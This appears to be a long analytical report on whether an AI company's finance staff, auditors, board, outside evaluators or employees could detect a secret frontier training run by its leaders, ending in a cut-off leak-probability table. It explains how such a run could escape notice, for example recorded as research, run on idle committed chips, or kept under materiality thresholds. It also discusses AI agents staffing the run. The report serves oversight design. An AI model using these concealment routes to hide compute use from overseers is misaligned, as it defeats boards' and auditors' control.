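Suppliers send their bills to the AI company's finance department, where staff are well placed to notice spending that nobody approved. They are much less likely to notice a new use for computing power that the company has already agreed to buy.

### One month's bill

Under agreements that run from May 2026 to May 2029, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. The fee was reduced for the first two months, so July was the first month at full price. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). AI companies rarely publish their invoice procedures, so the table shows the steps the July bill would usually go through at a large company.

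| Step | What happens | Who normally sees it | What would look odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Executives sign the contract and finance staff record what the company will owe | Finance chief, lawyers, directors for the largest deals | More capacity than any team's plans call for |
| Invoice | Accounts staff compare the bill with the contract | Accounts staff, the contract's manager | An unfamiliar supplier or site |
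| Approval | A budget holder confirms delivery and the finance chief approves the payment | Head of infrastructure, finance chief | A senior executive approving a bill that infrastructure managers normally handle |
| Allocation | Cost accountants divide the bill between research and serving customers | Cost accountants, the engineers who supply usage data | A sudden change in the split, or a manual correction with no reason given |
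| Budget comparison | Analysts compare spending with the plan | Analysts, department heads | A gap that no department can explain |
| Management report | The finance chief summarises the results | Senior executives, then directors in a shorter form | Higher research spending with little to show for it |

Because the fee is fixed, the budget holder only has to confirm that SpaceX made the chips available, whatever they were used for. Finance staff could first notice something unusual at the allocation step.

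Compute bills sometimes reach outsiders. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, an article in journalist Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, put Anthropic's 2024 spending with AWS at $1.35 billion, using figures from a confidential source. But a leaked total would expose a secret run only to someone who knew how much the company should have spent without it.

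### Research or cost of revenue

Accountants sort a compute bill by purpose. Serving customers counts as "cost of revenue", and experiments and training count as research and development. Investors watch cost of revenue closely because subtracting it from revenue gives gross profit.

Zitron also obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. TechSpot reported that they show revenue of $13.07 billion, cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, and research and development costs of $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft also received about 81 per cent of the cost of revenue, which is roughly $6.1 billion. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft nearly $17 billion and divided the sum between two headings, largely according to what it had used Microsoft's services for.

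An invoice for a block of chips doesn't contain that information, so accountants need usage data from engineers. A simple rule for dividing a bill is:

research cost = bill × research chip-hours ÷ (research chip-hours + customer chip-hours)

This version divides the cost of idle chips proportionally between the two activities. Another company might charge all idle time to research, which would change the figures even if the chips did the same work. The published accounts show only the final figures, and a reader cannot recalculate them without the usage data.

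Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built its own scheduling software, which spreads jobs across several clouds. One supplier's bill could therefore cover both research and service to customers in the same month. Engineers run this kind of software and define its job labels. If a label is wrong, even careful accountants will copy the mistake into the ledger.

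The SpaceX bill gives an idea of the effect. At the rental price used earlier, $1.25 billion buys about 456 million chip-hours, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use 21 million of them in a month. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers normally report 60 per cent of the hours as research, 30 per cent as customer service and 10 per cent as idle. The accountants would then charge $833 million to research and $417 million to cost of revenue. With a secret run on these chips, they might see one of four things:

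- The run takes the place of other experiments and engineers record it as research. Neither figure changes.
- The run uses idle chips and engineers record it as research. The research figure rises by $20 million.
- Engineers record the run's chips as idle. Neither figure changes, though other teams may wonder why they cannot have chips that nobody is using.
- Engineers record the run as customer service in hours that were previously idle. Cost of revenue rises by $40 million, or nearly 10 per cent, and sales do not.

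The total is $1.25 billion in every case. In the first two cases the accounts are also correct, because a secret training run is research, so directors could read them without learning anything about the model.

Recording the run as customer service would be the easiest of these to catch, since finance staff can compare that cost with sales. OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was about 43 per cent. Moving the $1.9 billion cost of a 10<sup>27</sup> run into cost of revenue would have cut the margin to 28 per cent. A 10<sup>26</sup> run would have cut it only to 41 per cent, a drop that a price reduction could easily explain.

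Outside estimates also depend on how a company divides its spending between training and inference. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's 2025 inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue, so if the company had mislabelled any of that spending, the estimate would have been wrong too.

Companies also sort costs by type, and the two systems are easy to confuse. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure for research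 alone at $9.7 billion. That is more than the entire compute expense, so it must include something else, presumably researchers' pay. A director who wants to know how much computing went into research needs a table that sorts costs both ways.

### Capacity the company has already bought

Anthropic's October 2026 filing listed about $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, about 70 per cent of which was non-cancellable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Totals vary with what they include. Forlini's was at most $567 billion, while Kahn's was as much as $750 billion because it included chip leases. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an amended filing a week later put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute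 and infrastructure.

A secret run on capacity like this may add no invoice, in which case checks for unapproved payments would not detect it. The run would still use chips that could have done other work. Finance staff might see this as an unusual amount of idle capacity, less research for the same money, or a change in the split between research and serving customers.

More of Anthropic's computing will soon have a fixed cost. Its new programme of dedicated data centres includes a lease with $125.2 billion of rent over five years, or about $2.1 billion a month. Tully adds that the company will sometimes buy the chips itself. Accountants usually spread the price of a purchased chip over its useful life, so the monthly charge is the same whether or not the chip is in use. Electricity might then be the only large bill that varies with use. A 10<sup>26</sup> run would use about 96,000 megawatt-hours,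 costing $7 million at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, while renting the same computing would cost $190 million.

A hidden run could also raise spending on something else. If a company is short of chips and its leaders take a block of committed capacity for the run, the company has to find other capacity for the work they displace. Replacement capacity for a customer-facing service would appear under a heading like Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute, and every invoice for it would be accurate. An analyst who examined those invoices would find ordinary customer traffic, and would learn more by asking why the committed chips were not enough.

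Cancellable contracts allow another check. If a company reports many idle chips but keeps paying for capacity it could cancel with 90 days' notice, it should be able to explain why. It may expect demand to grow, but then someone should have a forecast that supports this.

### Which runs would show up against the budget

According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.3 billion a month. The table compares this with the costs of the three example runs, each spread over 100 days.

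| | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in a 30-day month | $57,000 | $57 million | $570 million |
| Share of Anthropic's monthly compute expense | 0.002% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Budget gap if the company buys extra capacity | None that anyone would notice | Small for the company, large for one team | Large |
| Budget gap if it uses capacity already bought | None | None in the total | None in the total, but a large loss of capacity elsewhere |

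The 10<sup>26</sup> run is the hardest to judge because its visibility depends on how the company budgets compute. If analysts compare only the company's total spending with its plan, $57 million a month is well within the error of any forecast for a business growing this fast. But it could exceed a single team's entire compute budget, if teams have their own, and the team's manager would have to account for it. A board that wants finance staff to catch a run of this size would therefore need budgets for individual projects.

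The cost of even the largest run might look like ordinary growth in compute spending. Anthropic's quarterly compute expense rose by about $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters, enough to pay for two runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Older figures are a poor baseline because compute costs fell from 251 per cent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

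In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of compute costs, or about $2.08 for every dollar of compute. In the third quarter it took in $1.72. Had the ratio stayed the same, the third quarter's revenue would have gone with about $8.2 billion of compute, $1.7 billion less than the company actually spent. A 10<sup>27</sup> run would cost about that much in a quarter. Anthropic attributes its lower margin mainly to the high price of short-term compute, and there is no reason to doubt this. But an analyst at any company could test such an explanation by separating the effect of price from the effect of quantity:

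budget gap = (actual price − planned price) × actual chip-hours + (actual chip-hours − planned chip-hours) × planned price

Suppose a company planned to use a billion chip-hours at $2.50 each and actually used 1.2 billion at $2.74. It spent $788 million more than planned. Higher prices account for $288 million of this, and the other $500 million paid for 200 million extra chip-hours, about what a 10<sup>27</sup> run uses in a month. If managers blamed the whole gap on prices, the analyst could use the invoices and usage data to show that they were wrong.

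### What an analyst could ask the engineers

The finance department's own records cannot settle what the extra hours were for. An analyst could get much further with a few requests for usage data:

- Do the hours for research, customer service and idle chips add up to the capacity on the suppliers' statements?
- Which projects used the most research hours, who is responsible for each, and who approved its budget?
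- Do power readings agree that the chips in the idle category were idle?
- Has the computing needed to serve a million tokens risen, and if so, did engineers change the model or the service?
- Who changed a project's category after the month ended, and why?
- Why did the company rent short-term capacity while some of its committed chips were idle?

The second request would reveal the most about a run that engineers had correctly recorded as research. The analyst might get only a project name and an executive's assurance, but could then ask for the approved proposal. The fourth request would help with a run recorded as customer service, but none of the requests would expose the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP job.

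Analysts normally report to the finance chief, who can tell them to stop asking questions. The leaders of a secret project would have to either involve the finance chief or deceive them, and the finance chief may know the computing budget very well. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if this made customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's summary, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A finance chief who helps protect such a minimum would probably notice if a third of the research chips were no longer available for model development. But a secret run that used chips within the minimum would count towards it like any other research.

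Directors depend on what managers choose to report. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs its board, although a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Those directors could ask each quarter for a list of the largest research projects, taken directly from the usage data, and compare it with the projects they have heard about.

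## What outside auditors and audit committees would catch

The outside auditor, an accounting firm that examines the company's accounts every year, gives directors a check on the finance department. It reports to the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting. Auditors could miss a secret training run because they look for errors in the accounts, and the run need not cause any.

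### What an audit tests

If Anthropic's auditor included the July bill from SpaceX in a sample, the auditor would check that the contract existed, that the price matched it, that SpaceX delivered the capacity, and that Anthropic recorded the cost in the right month and under the right heading. For a bill this large, the auditor might also ask SpaceX directly to confirm the amount.

Besides checking samples, auditors compare the year's totals with earlier years and with revenue. They look for unusual manual entries, which managers can use to get around normal procedures. They also read board minutes and require senior executives to sign a letter stating that they have disclosed any fraud they know of.

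Two of these steps could lead an auditor towards a hidden run. One is checking the heading a cost is recorded under, which requires the engineers' usage data, and the other is reading the minutes, which might show that directors never approved a contract they should have. Neither step helps much if the run uses committed capacity and counts as research. The auditor would want to know whether the split between research and customer service was reasonable, but would have little reason to ask what each research project was for.

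Auditors use specialists to settle doubts about the accounts, such as the value of a patent. They could bring in a computing expert, but a correctly recorded training run would raise no doubt about the accounts for the expert to settle. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, includes a standard on hiring specialists in its *Auditing Standards*.

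### How large an error has to be

Auditors plan their work to find material errors, meaning those whose size or nature would matter to a reasonable investor. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), now AS 2105, uses the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?* points out that AS 2105 gives no other definition. The auditor must turn this test into a dollar amount for the financial statements as a whole, then set lower amounts for individual accounts to allow for errors that sampling misses.

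Many companies and auditors start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5 per cent is immaterial. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, addressed this rule in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). In the bulletin's example, errors overstate a company's profit by 4 per cent, and the managers and the auditor agree to leave them because no item is wrong by more than 5 per cent. The staff accept the percentage as a first step but say that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin is staff guidance, not a formal rule. Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reported that experts saw no reason to revise it after 25 years.

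The bulletin lists nine considerations that can make a small error material. They include whether the error masks a change in a trend, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' pay, or helps cover up a breach of regulations or loan terms. An error also matters more if it affects a part of the business that management has called important, or if it conceals an unlawful transaction.

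The last consideration is how precisely anyone could have measured the item, which bears directly on computing costs. A scheduler counts chip-hours almost exactly, so an auditor should tolerate little error in the count, but dividing the cost of idle chips takes judgement.

Intent also matters in judging whether an error is material. The SEC staff warn companies not to assume that a small error is immaterial if it was deliberate, since managers who falsify a number presumably think investors care about it. In practice, though, managers often argue that even an error above 5 per cent of earnings is immaterial, typically because earnings were unusually low that year, and the SEC generally defers to them.

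### What the threshold means for a training run

OpenAI made a large loss in 2025, so a percentage of profit would be a poor basis for the threshold. Auditors of loss-making companies often use 0.5 to 1 per cent of revenue instead. On OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion, that is about $65 million to $131 million, enough to buy a run of 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the rental price used earlier. The 10<sup>26</sup> run, at $190 million, would exceed the threshold, and the 10<sup>27</sup> run would cost at least 14 times as much as the threshold.

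The threshold rises as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports $16.8 billion for the third quarter. The same percentages of that nine-month total are $166 million to $331 million, so the cost of the 10<sup>26</sup> run is already near the bottom of the range.

An auditor might not catch even the larger runs, because the threshold applies to the size of an error, not the size of a payment. In the SEC's bulletin, a misstatement is an assertion in the accounts that departs from accounting rules. If a company spent $1.9 billion on a secret run and recorded it as research, its accounts would contain no misstatement.

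The table shows how a $190 million run would affect OpenAI's 2025 accounts under three treatments. The third assumes that accountants wrongly record the cost as a data-centre asset and spread it over five years, with a full year's charge to research in the first year.

| How the company records the run | Error in research cost | Error in cost of revenue | Error in the annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
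| As research | None | None | None |
| As customer service | $190 million too low (1%) | $190 million too high (2.5%) | None |
| As a data-centre asset | $152 million too low (0.8%) | None | $152 million too low |

The second treatment leaves the annual loss correct, and both errors are well under 5 per cent. The SEC's staff would still not let the company dismiss them. The staff say that one material error doesn't disappear because another cancels it out, and the second treatment would also distort the gross margin, a trend investors follow. If the auditor learned that managers had made the error on purpose, the case for calling it material would be stronger. So leaders give the auditor an error to find only if they disguise the run in the accounts.

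### Duties that don't depend on size

Several other rules cover errors or conduct of any size, or don't concern the accounts. Each is hardest to apply to a run that leaders keep secret but the company pays for and records correctly.

| Rule | What it requires | Would it cover a secret run that is correctly recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Books and records | Accounts that are accurate in reasonable detail | Only if a supporting record is false |
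| Internal control reports | Annual assessment of controls over financial reporting | Only if the run evaded a financial control |
| Related-party rules | Scrutiny and disclosure of dealings with insiders | Only if an insider, or an insider's company, was on the other side of a deal |
| Auditors' duties on illegal acts | The auditor must make sure the audit committee knows | Only if the run broke a law and the auditor found out |
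| Directors' duty of oversight | A working system for bringing serious problems to the board | Possibly, but courts apply it after the event |
| Officers' duty to inform the board | Executives must tell directors what they need to know | Probably, once someone discovers the run |

The books-and-records duty covers the widest range of false entries. It applies to companies whose securities are registered with the SEC and others that must file regular reports with it. Their records must be kept in "reasonable detail", meaning enough to satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs, and this standard doesn't depend on materiality. If executives told an engineer to relabel training hours as customer service, the company could be in breach even over the $190,000 fine-tuning job, and anyone who knowingly falsified the records could face criminal charges. Recording real research under a dull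 project name would be much harder to challenge.

Anthropic came under this duty when it went public in November 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that OpenAI said in June it had confidentially submitted a draft registration but hadn't decided on the timing. Submitting a confidential draft doesn't trigger the duty.

Managers of a listed company must assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work, and a large company's auditor must give a separate opinion. Under long-standing SEC rules, a newly listed company can leave both out of its first annual report. Anthropic would therefore first have to include them with its 2027 accounts, in early 2028. By then, a company could have completed four 100-day runs. Smaller companies can postpone the auditor's opinion for up to five years by claiming "emerging growth" status, but Anthropic did not tick that box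 in its original filing.

Even a perfect control report might not help, because the controls exist partly to ensure that management has authorised each transaction, and here management has. A board could change this by requiring its own approval for any computing project above a set cost, so that leaders who hid a large run would have to evade a financial control. The limit should be in dollars, because a rule about which models the company may train might not legally count as an accounting control. In 2024 a federal judge ruled, in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, that the law on accounting controls does not extend to cybersecurity controls.

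Related-party rules would apply if the chief executive's private company rented the chips to the AI company or received the finished model. The PCAOB has a standard, AS 2410, for auditing these transactions. As the SEC's staff describe it, even the rule of thumb that misstatements under 5 per cent are immaterial makes an exception for self-dealing or misappropriation by senior management. Executives who used company chips to train a model loyal to themselves would arguably be misappropriating them. But if the model belonged to the company and the chips came from an ordinary supplier, the auditor would see no related party.

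Auditors who discover an illegal act must tell the appropriate managers and make sure the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The law defines an illegal act as one that violates any law or binding regulation, which could include failing to send California a required summary of risks from internal models. Auditors would have difficulty discovering such a failure, because accountants have little training in AI law and are less likely to notice an offence the further it is from the accounts.

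Delaware law applies more directly to the people involved. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the company's directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

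Shareholders of an AI company could argue that knowing which models it trains is central to its business, as food safety was to Blue Bell's. But *Caremark* suits are hard to win. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith. The suits usually concern breaches of law, and courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for missing a business risk. Directors would have a good defence if executives had skilfully deceived them.

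Delaware courts expect officers to give the board information that matters to its decisions. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against an executive who had allegedly kept his pay talks from fellow directors during a merger. This duty comes closest to covering a secret run that was paid for and lawfully recorded, but it gives the board no way to find one. Directors do have a strong right under Delaware law to inspect company records for purposes related to their role, so a director who asked for the scheduler's list of large jobs would have a good claim to it.

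### WorldCom and Wirecard

Two of the best-known accounting frauds of this century show what audits can uncover and how long it may take. WorldCom, an American telephone company, paid other companies to carry its calls and should have recorded these fees as expenses straight away. From 2001 its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record some of them as assets, which made the company look profitable.

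The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not catch this. A committee of WorldCom's board later found that the company had repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the computerised ledger. In 2002 a small team of internal auditors under Cynthia Cooper searched that ledger, partly at night, and found large transfers labelled "prepaid capacity". Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the work, but she went to the chairman of the audit committee. When her team pressed the controller for documents supporting the entries, he admitted there were none. In June 2002, more than a year after the practice began, WorldCom announced that it had misclassified $3.8 billion.

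Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Managers had said the money was in trust accounts, most recently at two banks in the Philippines. The banks said Wirecard was not a client and documents showing otherwise were forged. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, without getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums at the time.

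The accounts at both companies contained a false statement that someone could check. Cooper's team could ask for the papers behind an entry, and EY could ask a bank whether it held the money. A truthfully recorded training run would pass both checks, because the invoice exists, the supplier would confirm it, and the research heading is correct. Sullivan and Wirecard's managers also needed their companies to look richer, whereas recording a run as research makes the company look poorer.

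Cooper's investigation is still the more useful precedent. Her department mostly reviewed operations and left the accounts to Andersen, so her team made the discovery outside its usual area of work, by repeatedly asking what a label meant. An internal auditor could ask the same about an unexplained project in the scheduler's log. The auditor would need access to the log, enough technical knowledge to understand it, and an audit committee that would listen even after the chief executive had told the auditor to stop.

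### What OpenAI's directors were not told

OpenAI's 2023 board dispute shows how much can happen outside the budgets, contracts and presentations that directors normally see. The board removed Sam Altman that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. She said Altman had not told directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

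Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two more episodes. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. An independent director learned of the test from an employee in the hallway while leaving a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

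These accounts come mainly from one side of a bitter dispute. A law firm hired by OpenAI's later board concluded that Altman's removal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI has also said that he had no financial interest in the fund. Nobody hid a frontier training run from these directors. Many employees knew about ChatGPT, which used a model the company had already trained.

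Still, the episode shows that a board can miss important events that hundreds of employees know about. Hiding a run from the board may be the easiest part of keeping it secret. An audit would not have revealed any of the product decisions, because none of them put a false number in the accounts. Related-party checks, however, are meant to find arrangements like the fund. The directors got their information from public news, a chance conversation and a request for paperwork, and a board can deliberately use only the last of these.

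### Who oversees Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic (2026) announced that its share registration took effect on 18 November, that trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and that the offering closed on 20 November. Seven companies that make chips or supply computing, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares without ordinary voting rights. Some of the outsiders who know the most about Anthropic's hardware are therefore shareholders with almost no formal say in the company.

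The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove those it elects, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended filing from 17 November. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that issuing more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' majority.

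The trust is the stronger safeguard against a secret project, because it keeps the executives from choosing most of the board. But Popular AI notes that the filing gives it no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to learn of a problem from someone else and then replace directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that to sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit.

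The founders' majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee, though a newly listed company has up to a year to fill every seat with independent directors. Federal rules require that committee to have a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting, and the authority and money to hire its own advisers. The committee could hire an engineer to compare suppliers' statements with the scheduler's log.

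The board also has a safety and risk committee. Under Anthropic's policy, Sharma reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessments of its models' risks are adequate. The policy requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when an assessment relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers create anyway. The assessments can reveal internal models that investors would not learn about from financial records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August 2026 assessment disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that the company had no plans to ship. But the people who sign off on the assessments are among those who would run a secret project.

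Going public creates one new risk for leaders who hide a training run. Anthropic has told investors that a board committee helps oversee the safety and security of its models. If executives were hiding a frontier model from that committee, the statement could be misleading, and investors could sue over it even if every number in the accounts was right.

### Evaluators with desks in the building

The closest thing to an auditor of training itself is a recent experiment at Anthropic. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Mowshowitz reads the stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic will keep the evaluators whatever its rivals do,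 but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work and would publish its results. The evaluators are not allowed to own shares in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

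Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is close to worthless as oversight. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would fail the legal independence test for accountants, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These weaknesses are serious if a chief executive has something to hide, since the evaluators work there by permission. But withdrawing access would be conspicuous, and six technically skilled people inside the building could recognise an unexplained training run far more easily than an accountant.

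An audit committee could compare the auditor's figures for the computing the company paid for with the evaluators' list of training runs known to staff, and ask management to explain any gap. Anthropic treats compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, so the committee would probably have to do this in private.

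## How many people a run needs and whether they would speak

Auditors and evaluators would have far less to work out if someone who knew about a secret run told them. The chance of that depends on how many people the run needs, how many of them would realise there was something to report, and what would happen to them if they reported it.

### Counting the people behind a model

Developers often publish a list of everyone who contributed to a model. Most of these lists have become very long.

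| Model | Year | People named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 31 |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 2022 | 19 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | More than 250 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

The lists greatly overstate how many people a secret run would need. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 includes staff who worked on safety tests, the launch and legal questions, and DeepSeek's includes data annotators and business staff. Only about twenty of the GPT-4 names appear under "training run babysitting", which meant watching the run and fixing problems. But the lists also leave out some people a run needs, such as the technicians who replace broken chips.

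In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation in which Sam Altman asked colleagues how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch, using what the company had learned since. Alex Paino, who had worked on pre-training for both GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5, which was new work at the time, had taken hundreds of people.

A secret project would probably fall between these two cases. Leaders who wanted a model better than any their colleagues knew about could not just repeat an old run, but they could use the software, data and methods that hundreds of colleagues had developed openly. The secret team would have to solve only the new problems. It seems reasonable to guess that ten to fifty people would have to know that they were training a frontier model. No one has tested this, and a run that depended on an untried method could need many more.

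### Who has to understand what

Far more people would help with the run than would understand it. The numbers below are rough guesses for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 29,000 chips.

| Group | What the work itself would show them | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the project | Its purpose, and that the board doesn't know | 1 to 5 |
| Training team | That a very capable model is in training | 5 to 30 |
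| Evaluation staff | How capable the model is | 2 to 15 |
| Cluster and security administrators | That a large job has unusual access restrictions | 5 to 20 |
| Compute planners and finance staff | That a project has a large allocation | 5 to 20 |
| Technicians, storage staff and on-call engineers | That certain machines are busy and sometimes fail | Dozens or more |

Only the first group would necessarily know that anyone was deceiving the board. The training team would know their work was confidential, but most work on unreleased models is. Researchers also seldom see board papers, so the team could reasonably assume the directors had approved the project. A company could therefore have fifty people who knew about the run and only three who knew it was improper.

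This makes a deliberate leak less likely, since people rarely report a project they believe is authorised. It also makes an accidental leak more likely, because a researcher who thinks the board knows about a model has no reason to avoid mentioning it to a director. An OpenAI director heard about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India this way. To prevent this, the leaders would have to give the team a reason to keep the project from directors in particular, and some of the team would find that strange.

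### AI agents in place of witnesses

Companies increasingly give the work in the middle of that table to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In January 2026 Anthropic told *Fortune* that AI wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the company's code. Engineers still choose the tasks and check the results, so this doesn't mean the company could do without that share of its engineers. But an agent that watches a run overnight and restarts it after a failure replaces an engineer who might have wondered what the run was for.

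AI agents are more likely to replace the training team than the technicians, because a person still has to install new chips by hand. The people who understand the most about a run could therefore be replaced first, and the remaining staff would see only that the machines are busy.

But agents produce evidence that human colleagues don't. An agent needs written instructions, whereas an engineer can agree to a plan in conversation and leave no record. The software that runs the agent normally stores these instructions, along with the commands it issued and often its reasoning. If Anthropic completes its planned central records of AI development, those records would include a detailed account of any secret project that used agents on the company's ordinary systems. The leaders might be able to restrict access to them, so how useful the records are to a board depends on who else has a copy.

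An AI agent may also refuse. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. One of its tests of legitimacy is whether people act openly or rely on concealment.

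This protection has several gaps. Most of the tasks in a secret run, such as fixing a data loader, look like ordinary research, so a model that was willing to refuse might never see a reason to. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust the model's judgement and a false accusation could do serious harm. A refusal might therefore be visible only to the person who made the request, whereas a human engineer who refused could still go to a director.

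### A formula for leaks

People who doubt that anyone could keep a large secret usually argue that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this argument into a formula, mainly to show that claims such as a faked moon landing are implausible:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>))

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that none of the N people exposes the secret in a year is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year that would expose the secret. If leaks occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of none in t years is exp(−t × rate), and L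 is 1 minus that probability.

Finding p is the difficult part. Grimes took three secrets that had come out, assumed that each had a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it did, and solved the equation for p.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
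| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to be generous to the conspirators. The next table applies both the lowest and the highest figures to groups of different sizes. The group in the last row is roughly the size of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

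| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
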